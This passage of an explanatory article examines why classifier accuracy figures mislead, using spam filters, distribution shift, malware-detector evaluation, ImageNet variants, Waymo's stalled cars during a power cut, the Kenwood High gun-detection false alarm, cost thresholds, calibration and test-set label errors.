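A spammer earns nothing from a delivered message unless someone acts on it. Suppose a filter delivers 100,000 of a spammer's million messages, and 50 people reply. Visible padding might raise the number delivered to 500,000, but if it makes the message so strange that only 5 in every 100,000 recipients reply, the spammer receives only 25 replies. Dalvi and colleagues built this limit into their model, in which the adversary leaves a message alone when disguising it would cost more than delivery is worth. Hidden text and fluent rewriting weaken the limit because they change what the filter processes without making the message less convincing. They don't remove it, because a fraudulent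 message that avoids the word "prize" still has to tell its reader what to do.

Spammers also have to send test messages to find a disguise that works. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spams past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A small organisation with an unusual filter may therefore be safer, at least from mass mailings, than you would expect from the filter's accuracy. Rewriting a spam is cheap when many recipients get the same version. At the 0.17 cents per version that Josten and Weis calculated, writing a separate version for each of 10 million recipients would cost about $17,000, which a spammer with a very low response rate might not earn back.

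The most important limit on how senders adapt is that most fraudulent messages have to lead the recipient somewhere, and websites and servers are harder to replace than words or web addresses. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) summarises data from Cofense, which sells phishing protection. In 2025, 76% of the web addresses that started an infection appeared only once among Cofense's customers, so a list of known addresses would have missed them. But 94% of those addresses used infrastructure that Cofense had seen before.

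Senders who rely on the same service can all be hurt at once when it is disrupted, and rewording their messages won't restore it. In March 2026, Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that rented phishing tools to criminals. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that phishing linked to the service then fell by 92% and that no single competitor had replaced it at a similar scale by the end of June. Microsoft was assessing its own operation, and the figure doesn't cover phishing as a whole. Some of Tycoon2FA's customers may have moved to several smaller services.

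Some malicious emails contain no link or attachment for a filter to check. According to the Cofense data, 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational, written to get the recipient to reply or carry out a routine task, such as making a payment. A filter can judge these emails only by their wording, the sender's record and any history between the sender and recipient.

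## What happens when the data change after training

A filter can also lose accuracy when nobody is trying to deceive it. People change jobs, companies start new promotions and holidays arrive, so the mail changes while the filter's weights stay fixed after training. Distribution shift is the term researchers use for a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use.

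### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* stand for a message's features and *y* for its label. The probability of any combination of the two can be written in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x) = P(x | y) × P(y)

*A review of spam email detection* (Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of shift, each of which begins with a change in one of these terms.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, someone who books a holiday in Portugal starts to receive mail from hotels and a car-hire firm. These messages would have been legitimate a year earlier too, but the filter trained on few like them, so its weights for their words are little better than guesses.

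In prior probability shift, the proportion of each class, P(y), changes, but the distribution of features within each class, P(x | y), does not. Fawcett describes a surge of spam in 2002, after many unprotected mail servers came online in Asia and spammers began sending through them. The surge fits this definition if the spam read much as before and only its share of the mail changed.

In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. A person looking for a house may sign up for every mortgage offer a broker sends. Once they have bought a house, they no longer want the same offers.

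Real changes often mix the three, and which kind a filter faces depends partly on its features. Before the "Nigerian money" scam, whose senders asked for help moving a fortune out of a Nigerian bank, the words "nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong signs of spam. A person would say a new kind of spam had appeared but the meaning of "spam" had not changed. For a filter that only counts words, the same words now went with a different label, which is concept shift.

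Fawcett also looked for words that suddenly became common in one man's archive of spam from 2002. "Nigeria" and "lagos" surged in week 18 and "christmas" late in the year, while "free" and "click" came and went throughout. Some spam was permanent, some was seasonal and some never came back, so spam was not drifting steadily from one topic to the next.

### When only the share of spam changes

Prior probability shift is the easiest kind to correct, because the evidence in a message keeps its meaning. Suppose half of a filter's training mail was spam, and the filter gives a new message a 90% probability of being spam. That is odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds in training were 1 to 1, so the message's words must have a combined likelihood ratio of 9. If spam then falls to 10% of the mail, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and

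new odds = 1/9 × 9 = 1

or a probability of 50%. The same evidence that made the message almost certainly spam now leaves it as likely to be legitimate.

Counting messages gives the same result. Suppose this evidence appears in 9% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. Among 500 spams and 500 legitimate messages, 45 spams and 5 legitimate messages have it, so 90% of the messages with it are spam. Among 100 spams and 900 legitimate messages, 9 of each have it, so 50% of the messages with it are spam.

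The general correction is

new odds = reported odds × (new prior odds ÷ prior odds in training)

To keep blocking only messages with at least a 90% probability of being spam, an operator would have to raise the threshold to a reported probability of about 98.8%, or odds of 81 to 1. In the month of real mail, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%, so a likelihood ratio of 9 would have meant an 81% probability of spam on the day with the lowest share and 99% on the day with the highest.

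The current share of spam is hard to know because nobody has checked the labels of today's mail. Fawcett suggests a running average that gives recent days more weight, but considers the best method an open question. Research collections are little help, because their share of spam ranges from 16.6% to 88.2%. The correction also depends on the likelihood ratios still being right, and they may not be in the other two kinds of shift.

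### Filters tested on somebody else's mail

Jáñez-Martino and colleagues measured how well spam filters work on mail that may differ in every way from the mail used to train them. They used five public collections dated between 2000 and 2010, including Ling-Spam, a version of the Enron mail and the 2007 TREC collection. They trained four filters on each collection, combining two learning methods (naive Bayes and a support vector machine) with two ways of turning words into numbers. They then tested every filter on its own collection, using ten-fold cross-validation, and on the other four.

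The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of naive Bayes filters that gave more weight to words found in few messages.

| Trained on | Ling-Spam | SpamAssassin | Enron-Spam | TREC 2007 | CSDMC 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam (2000) | **99.1** | 74.5 | 81.8 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| SpamAssassin (2002–2006) | 86.5 | **97.4** | 75.6 | 75.9 | 88.8 |
| Enron-Spam (2006) | 92.0 | 64.3 | **97.6** | 81.7 | 70.8 |
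| TREC 2007 | 94.1 | 84.1 | 83.5 | **96.7** | 85.7 |
| CSDMC 2010 | 51.2 | 93.9 | 72.2 | 77.4 | **95.5** |

Every filter scored above 95% on its own collection, and most lost between 10 and 30 points on other collections. The filter trained on CSDMC, a collection made for a data-mining contest, had the worst result in the table. It misclassified 48.8% of Ling-Spam and flagged 56% of the linguists' legitimate messages as spam, whereas delivering everything unfiltered would have been right 83% of the time. A version that used plain word counts did even worse, at 33% accuracy.

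The source of the mail seems to have affected accuracy more than its age. The CSDMC filter was 94% accurate on SpamAssassin mail, which was several years older than the filter's training data but, like that data, came largely from public forums. The experiment can't separate the three kinds of shift, because the collections differ in topic, in their share of spam and in who decided what counted as spam.

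A further test used only spam, from an archive that one recipient, Bruce Guenter, has published since 1998. Filters trained on Enron-Spam caught 81% to 91% of his English-language spam from 2010 and 2018, probably because their training data included some of his earlier spam. All four filters trained on the TREC mail caught more of the 2018 spam than of the 2010 spam, and one caught 97%. Because the archive contains no legitimate mail, a filter can score well by flagging nearly everything, so the higher 2018 rates don't show that the filters became more accurate. The filter that caught 97% had also flagged 73% of the legitimate Enron mail.

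### How mixing old and new samples inflates a score

The high scores on the diagonal of that table come from cross-validation, which splits a collection at random, so a filter may have trained on messages sent after the ones it has to classify.

The clearest measurements of this effect come from research on malicious software. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. Drebin is a linear support vector machine that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls operating system functions. The team first trained and tested the detectors on a random mix of apps from all three years, then trained them only on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the two later years. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan,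 McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, using Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features.

Both studies report the F₁ score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | Apps from | F₁, years mixed | F₁, trained on 2014 and tested on later years |
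|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Mixing helps so much because malicious apps come in families of close variants. A random split usually puts at least one member of each family in the training data, which helps the detector recognise the other variants in the test. A family that first appears next year has no variants in the training data. Spam campaigns consist of many near-identical messages, so randomly splitting a collection of mail should have the same effect, though neither study tested this.

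Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test, two of which concern dates. Every training sample must be older than every test sample, and within each period of the test, the harmless and malicious samples must come from the same dates. If the dates differ, a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by recognizing functions introduced in a later version of Android. Breaking the second rule can distort a score in either direction. It raised Drebin's score to 0.77 in the first study and lowered it to 0.30 in the second.

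The third rule is that the test must contain a realistic share of malicious samples, which for Android apps is between 6% and 19%. The detector Drebin, trained on a set that was 90% malicious and tested on apps from later years, scored 0.45 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.94 when 90% were. The second score was higher only because that test contained few harmless apps for Drebin to flag by mistake.

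The writers of malicious software adapt to detectors, so these drops do not come only from ordinary change. The studies may understate the problem, because they left out apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, and these are likely to be the hardest to classify. The larger study also does not support the hope raised by the first that neural networks would age better, since DeepDrebin's performance fell more than that of the simpler program it was built to improve on.

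### New photographs of the same things

Researchers can use photographs to study shift without an adversary. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a second ImageNet test set as similar as possible to the first. They took pictures from the same website, Flickr, that people had uploaded around the same time as the originals. They hired workers on the same online marketplace and gave them the same instructions for checking the labels. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures in the same 1,000 categories.

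Nearly every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that started the field's rapid progress in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 test pictures, chance could account for about one point of the drop.

An obvious suspect is overuse of the old test. Researchers had been choosing between designs by their scores on it for almost ten years, and in effect this fits the designs to those particular pictures. If that were the cause, the newest models, which had been through the most rounds of selection, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. The scores on the two sets lie close to a straight line,

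new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in per cent, so each point gained on the old test went with 1.11 points on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they picked only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, scores returned almost exactly to their original level. A small difference in how workers had selected pictures had therefore lowered scores by about as much as five years of progress had raised them.

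*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared models with five people who had trained on the 1,000 categories, using pictures from both sets. The researchers first had 40,000 pictures relabelled so that naming any suitable object in a picture counted as correct. The people were as accurate on the new photographs as on the old ones, while every model did worse. The study tested only five people, and most people could not name the many dog breeds in ImageNet without training. The best models of 2020 had also caught up with the best of the five overall. Still, the study is the best evidence there is that people have an advantage over models when the data change mildly.

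In 2019, Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a collection of pictures that deliberately show household objects in unusual positions. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), 113 of its categories overlap with ImageNet's, giving 18,574 pictures for comparing results, and its licence forbids tuning models on them. Leading models scored about 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

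Part of that drop came from giving the models whole scenes, often with several objects in them, rather than from odd angles. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, found that giving them only the part of the picture that contained the object improved performance by around 20–30%, though they still did far worse than on ImageNet. He also found that many of the pictures were hard for people, and that those that were easy for models tended to be easy for people too. The original figure therefore overstates how badly models misjudge objects that a person would recognise at a glance.

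### Whether better scores and broader data close the gap

The straight line in ImageNetV2 can be read as reassuring, because if accuracy on new data rises in step with accuracy on the old test, researchers can improve both by working on the benchmark. Models trained on a much wider range of pictures seem to do even better than the line predicts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) described one of the first, OpenAI's CLIP. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web and could match a photograph to the name of a category without training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP and an ordinary network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. CLIP scored 70.1% on ImageNetV2 and 72.3% on ObjectNet, while ResNet-101 scored 64.3% and 32.6%.

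More recent models of this type do better still. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on ImageNetV2 and 88.2% on ObjectNet for its largest model, which learned from several billion pictures and captions. The straight line of 2019 would have predicted 74.6% on ImageNetV2. The forty-point drop on ObjectNet is gone, although that score covers fewer categories and so doesn't show that odd angles are now easier than ordinary ones. General language models now do well on HateCheck, which suggests that text classifiers have improved in a similar way.

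The opposing view is that such models have not learned to handle unfamiliar data, but have seen more kinds of data in training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training CLIP models on a large web collection filtered to contain only natural photographs, with no drawings, paintings or other renditions. These models did much worse on renditions than models whose training data had included some. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness therefore came from having such pictures in its training data.

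Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) challenge the straight-line relationship between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on shifted data in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched the standard tests of distribution shift for groups of examples on which models with higher benchmark accuracy did worse, and found some, sometimes making up more than half of a test set. Because they were looking for such groups, their result doesn't establish how often a user would encounter one. But it shows that average accuracy on shifted data can rise with benchmark accuracy while some users get a worse classifier.

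The two sides disagree more about what to call the measurements than about the measurements themselves. It makes little difference to someone who runs a mail service whether a filter copes with Portuguese hotel bookings because it generalises well or because its billion training messages included some. The distinction matters when a kind of message arrives that nobody has collected. No amount of extra mail from the early 2000s would have taught the filters that Hotoğlu and colleagues tested how to handle text from a language model. Broader data is probably the best general remedy, and the evidence for it in image recognition is strong, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will cope with the next change. A high score on familiar data doesn't show whether it will.

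### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals across the city went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Many stopped at junctions and stayed there.

According to Waymo's first public account of the power cut, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that it was safe to go, and wait for an answer. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that the staff fell behind.

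Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Signals began to fail at about noon, and the company says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At around 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The Voice of San Francisco reports from a later city hearing that the company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The number on duty that evening is not public.

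Such a system can quickly become overloaded. In an invented example with 800 cars and 70 staff, if each car sends one help request a day, the staff receive about 33 an hour. If each car sends one every ten minutes, they receive 4,800 an hour, or more than one a minute per person. The software could be equally good at recognising signals in both cases.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more from which a car could not proceed without outside help, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of these stops had causes other than dark signals, such as traffic jams, but even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four signals crossed. This is consistent with the claim that the cars usually recognised what was in front of them.

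The city's records fit less well with the claim that the early hours were uneventful. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same commission on behalf of the emergency services, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In one, the first firefighters sent to the burning substation, at 2:18 p.m., had to spend time moving a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times from about 3 p.m. and were mostly put on hold. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late because a stationary Waymo car was in its way.

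These records don't show why any particular car stopped, and the agency warns that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Data on where each car stopped and for how long could settle the matter, but they are confidential. Waymo's account of the delay is plausible and specific, but it is the only source outsiders have on what the cars recognised.

If that account is right, the inputs were familiar but unusually frequent. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each request was sensible on its own, and testing one dark signal at a time would not have revealed the problem, which arose only when hundreds of cars requested confirmation in the same hour.

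The company's remedy resembles the correction for a changed share of spam. Dark traffic signals are rare on an ordinary evening, so it makes sense for a car to check when it detects one. Such checks are unnecessary when a whole district has lost power, because dark signals are then expected. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and its product director Chinmay Jain said, as quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". A human driver would have recognized the outage from the dark windows along the street.

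The company has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about unlit signals. Both changes deal with power cuts, a problem Waymo now knows about. The SFMTA is more worried about an earthquake, which could bring down communications, start fires and close evacuation routes while a much larger fleet is on the road. The agency asked the commission to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans and rehearse them with the city.

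## Why a high accuracy figure can hide costly errors

A plain accuracy figure counts every error equally. A success rate for Waymo's cars during the power cut, for example, would give the car that held up an ambulance the same weight as one that stopped on an empty street. Readers often also can't tell how many errors the figure represents, or what it is a percentage of. Google's figures for Gmail, its email service, have both problems.

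### What "99.9% blocked" leaves out

Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. Ten million a minute is 14.4 billion a day. If that is 99.9% of all the bad messages, the number that still get through is

14.4 billion × 0.001 / 0.999 ≈ 14.4 million a day

Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks* gives a slightly higher count, around 15 billion blocked a day, and equates it with the 99.9%, which would mean about 15 million get through. Firstpost (2019) cites an estimate of 1.5 billion Gmail users, so 14 or 15 million a day works out at roughly one bad message per user every hundred days. That is a very good filter for users, but 14 million deliveries a day are still worth a lot to the senders. The number delivered could be much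 lower, because the stated rate is "more than" 99.9%, and a filter that blocked 99.99% would let through only a tenth as many.

The denominator is harder to identify. In 2015 Google announced that less than 0.1% of the email in the average Gmail inbox was spam. Van Allen (2015) reported this under the headline *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, which is a different claim. Suppose 1,000 legitimate messages and one spam message reach an inbox in a month. About 0.1% of the inbox is spam whether the filter stopped 99 other spam messages or 9,999, but the filter blocked 99% of spam in the first case and 99.99% in the second. The two claims agree only if a person is sent about as much spam as legitimate mail.

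Google's later figures are also hard to reconcile. Zand and Eranti (2017), in *Understanding differences between corporate and consumer Gmail threats*, reported that Gmail was stopping more than 10 million unsafe or unwanted emails a minute. If that was 99.9% of the total, about 14 million a day were getting through. Yet Firstpost reports that in February 2019 Google announced that new filters were blocking 100 million spam messages a day on top of the 99.9%, which is about seven times the 14 million. The volume of spam may have grown in between, or the 99.9% may refer to a narrower set of messages.

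The current claim also lacks a false positive rate. The 2015 announcement included one, reporting that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. If we guess that each of 1.5 billion users received ten wanted messages a day, a rate of 0.05% would send 7.5 million of those messages to spam every day.

### When the target is rare

False positives matter most when a classifier looks for something rare. Suppose a detector scans 1,000,000 bags, of which 10 contain a weapon. It catches 99% of the weapons and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other bags. On average, it flags about 10 bags that contain a weapon and about 1,000 that don't.

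| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags with a weapon | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Bags without a weapon | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The detector is 99.9% accurate, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. An alarm multiplies the odds that a weapon is present by 990 (its likelihood ratio), but those odds start at only about 1 to 100,000. A detector that never flagged anything would be even more accurate, at 99.999%, but would miss every weapon. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

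Human review can help a great deal. If a reviewer dismisses 99% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real weapons, about 10 false alarms remain alongside 9.4 real weapons. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. But an object wrongly flagged as a gun may well look like one to a person who sees the same image, and review then removes fewer than 99% of the false alarms.

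The alarm rate in Baltimore's city schools is much higher than in this example. The district uses Evolv scanners at 27 high schools, where students make about 14,000 entries each morning. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that roughly 30% of entries set off an alert, nearly always because of something like a laptop or a drink can. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or some 750,000 in a 180-day school year. The district found no weapons in one school year and, by the time of the report, a single BB gun in the next.

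The scanners may have found almost no weapons because they deter students from bringing them, as a district official suggested, because few students ever brought them, or because the scanners missed some. The US Federal Trade Commission had alleged that Evolv's scanners failed to detect weapons in schools several times. With so few weapons found, the district can't tell from its own records what share the scanners catch.

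### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

In neighbouring Baltimore County, which has a separate school district and a different system, a false alarm led police to point guns at students. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Software from the company Omnilert flagged him as possibly holding a gun, and about twenty minutes later police detained all four teenagers, who had no weapon.

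Omnilert's software searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms. Alerts that meet a set threshold go first to the company's monitoring staff and then to the school system (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The students sued the company, the county and the school board in November 2026. Their complaint alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and that Omnilert's staff looked at an image before approving it (International Business Times UK, *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*). No court has ruled on the allegations, but the company has also described a review by its staff. Its spokesperson told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company had "verified and forwarded" it within seconds (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*).

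The software may not have reacted to the bag itself. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found after AI tool said student had a gun* reports that Maryland's inspector general for education concluded the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed problems with the image, including how the bag was lit.

The next reviewers correctly cancelled the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that it went out at 7:04 p.m. and that two school safety officials and a police officer who works with the schools had finished reviewing it by 7:06. Under the district's rules, the cancellation should have ended the matter. But other staff, including the school's principal, also received alerts for information only. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police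 officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

The principal told investigators that she had not noticed the cancellation until later. She had opened the alert on her phone and enlarged the image, and the inspector general found that doing this could make someone miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The students' lawyers say she overrode the cancellation. They also allege that the officers who responded had the picture and failed to examine it before drawing their guns.

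In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Kelleher quotes one of the lawyers as saying that people had "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". That fits some of the people involved better than others. The three who cancelled the alert clearly used their own judgement. The principal looked at the image and the video herself, and she may have agreed with the software rather than deferred to it. Omnilert's reviewers had apparently agreed with it too, and such shared mistakes make human review less effective than it seems.

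How often the system is wrong depends on what counts as an error. The inspector general reported thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports instead that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. These claims differ because an alert about a real gun on an officer's belt would be correct but would not require a call. Still, most of the alerts were probably false. In WMAR-2 News's *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, a lawyer for the students says the county has 12 false positives a day.

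Software that is almost never wrong could still produce twelve false positives a day. The district has more than 7,000 cameras connected to the system. If the software checked one image per second from each camera for ten hours, it would process about 250 million images a day, and 12 false positives would be one in every 21 million images. A vendor could truthfully advertise that rate, but the figure would be of little use to staff who have to respond to the alerts.

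The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyses objects and does not consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that bias played a part. A classifier can make more errors for one group than another even when group membership is not an input, for example if its training images show some skin tones or lighting conditions less often. Comparing false alarm rates between groups of students would be a better test than checking what the software takes as input.

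### Setting a threshold from the costs

Omnilert defends frequent false alarms as less harmful than missed guns. It told WMAR-2 News that its system sends people anything that could be a firearm "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". Androutsopoulos and colleagues set a spam filter's threshold using a rule that comes from comparing the average harm of each choice. That rule helps show how far Omnilert's argument can justify false alarms.

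Let *p* be the probability that an item is bad, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging the item is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average. Letting it through costs *p* × C_FN on average. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

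Suppose a delivered spam message does 1 unit of harm and a lost legitimate message does 10. If a message has a 95% probability of being spam, flagging it does 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units of harm on average and delivering it does 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the filter should flag it. The same holds for any message whose probability of being spam is above 10/11, or about 91%.

The threshold can also fall below 50% when delivering a bad message does more harm than losing a legitimate one. If delivering a phishing message that could empty a bank account does 50 units of harm and losing a legitimate message does 10, the filter should flag any message whose probability of being phishing is above 10/60, or about 17%.

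The more accurate of two filters can do more harm. Suppose each filter processes 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones. The first misses 50 spam messages and blocks no legitimate ones, so it is 99.5% accurate. The second misses 10 spam messages and blocks 20 legitimate ones, so it is 99.7% accurate. If a delivered spam message does one unit of harm and a blocked legitimate message does ten, the first filter's errors do 50 units of harm and the second's do 210.

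In practice, the harm an error does is hard to estimate. Fawcett notes that the organisers of a 2003 spam-filtering contest capped the false positive rate at 1% without explaining why. Even for one user, the harm from losing a legitimate message depends on the message. Cormack compares an advertisement from an airline's loyalty programme, an electronic ticket and a message from a spouse asking the recipient to come home at once. Losing the advertisement hardly matters. Losing the ticket does matter, but a traveller will notice that it is missing and look for it. The spouse's message is urgent and unexpected, so the recipient has no reason to look for it.

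The harm from errors isn't always proportional to their number, either. Ken Schneider, chief technology officer of the filtering company BrightMail, argued that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users then have to search their spam folders. On this view, the first false positive that a user discovers does far more harm than the loss of one message, since it adds a chore that the filter was meant to remove.

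For gun detection, the formula partly supports Omnilert. If missing a real gun is 1,000 times as bad as making a reviewer look at a harmless picture, the system should send the reviewer anything with more than about a 0.1% probability of being a gun, and nearly all alerts will be false. Sending armed officers to confront teenagers does far more harm than making someone look at a picture, so it needs a much higher threshold. The district's procedure allowed for this difference by requiring safety staff to validate an alert before anyone called the police. At Kenwood, an alert led to an armed police response after safety staff had already rejected it.

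A low threshold also doesn't help when the cameras don't show the gun. A county councilman pointed out that the same system had failed to detect a hidden gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025.

### Whether a confidence score means what it appears to mean

The threshold formula works only if *p* is a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the messages it rates as 90% likely to be spam are spam. If a filter rates 1,000 messages at 99% and only 950 of them are spam, a user who relies on the score will lose 50 legitimate messages instead of the expected 10.

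Calibration is separate from accuracy and ranking. Naive Bayes filters often classify messages correctly even though their probabilities are too extreme. Squaring the odds that a filter reports for every message would turn a probability of 90% into 99% without changing the order of the messages or the area under the ROC curve. A filter can therefore rank first on a benchmark even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

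Neural networks often have this problem. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) grouped predictions by their stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. For a 110-layer network that sorted small pictures into 100 categories, the average gap was about 16.5 percentage points. They found that a simple method called temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data, could reduce the gap. With two categories and a divisor of 2, for example, a confidence of 99.9% falls to about 97%. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's gap to about 1.3 points without changing its answers.

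The remedy depends on the held-out data resembling later data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods on pictures with increasing amounts of artificial damage and found that good calibration on ordinary pictures did not guarantee good calibration on damaged ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks preserved calibration better than temperature scaling did, but its calibration also got worse. A change in the share of spam can also spoil calibration.

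A confidence score usually measures how far an input is from the boundary between categories, and an input can be far from that boundary because it is unlike anything in the training data. A filter that adds up evidence raises the score with each additional word associated with spam, however strange the whole message is. Many classifiers also divide 100% among the categories they were trained on. A network trained only on cats and dogs will split it between those two when given a picture of a bus, and may assign nearly all of it to one.

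A person who receives an alert rated 90%, like the one in the Kenwood complaint, will naturally take it to mean that nine times out of ten there is a gun. If Omnilert's alerts commonly carry ratings that high, this can't be right, because fewer than 1% of them required the police. The rating may measure how closely an object resembles the guns in the training images, which is useful for ranking alerts but is not the probability that a student is armed.

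### What a test without errors can establish

A perfect test result also has limits, and they can be calculated. If a classifier's true error rate is *p*, the probability that it makes no errors in *n* independent random trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the true rate were above 0.1%, a test with no errors would therefore occur less than 5% of the time. This is what it means to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%. For an error-free test of *n* messages, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support Google's 2015 figure of 0.05% for wanted mail, a filter would need to classify about 6,000 legitimate messages without a mistake.

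An error rate based on only a few errors is imprecise. SpamAssassin marked 6 of 9,038 legitimate messages as spam, a false positive rate of 0.07%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.14%, so the true rate could plausibly be twice the measured one.

The bound applies to the average error rate over the whole test. If 30 of the 3,000 messages were in Portuguese and the filter classified all of them correctly, its error rate on Portuguese mail could still be nearly 10%. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand copies of one newsletter, or 3,000 images of the same empty corridor from one camera, are closer to a single trial.

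For rare targets, it may be impossible to collect enough real cases. To show that it misses at most 1% of weapons, a detector would have to catch about 300 without a miss. At 10 weapons per million bags, that would require screening about 30 million bags. Testers therefore pack weapons into bags themselves, but a student who wants to hide a gun may pack it differently, so the test result may not apply. Spam filter tests have a similar limit. The guarantee from a test covers messages drawn at random from the same source as the test messages, and a sender who tries one wording after another is not choosing messages at random.

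### Mistakes in the answer key

Benchmark scores also become less reliable near the top of the scale, because some of the test labels are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to find suspicious labels in ten common test sets of images, text and audio, then asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the standard ImageNet test set.

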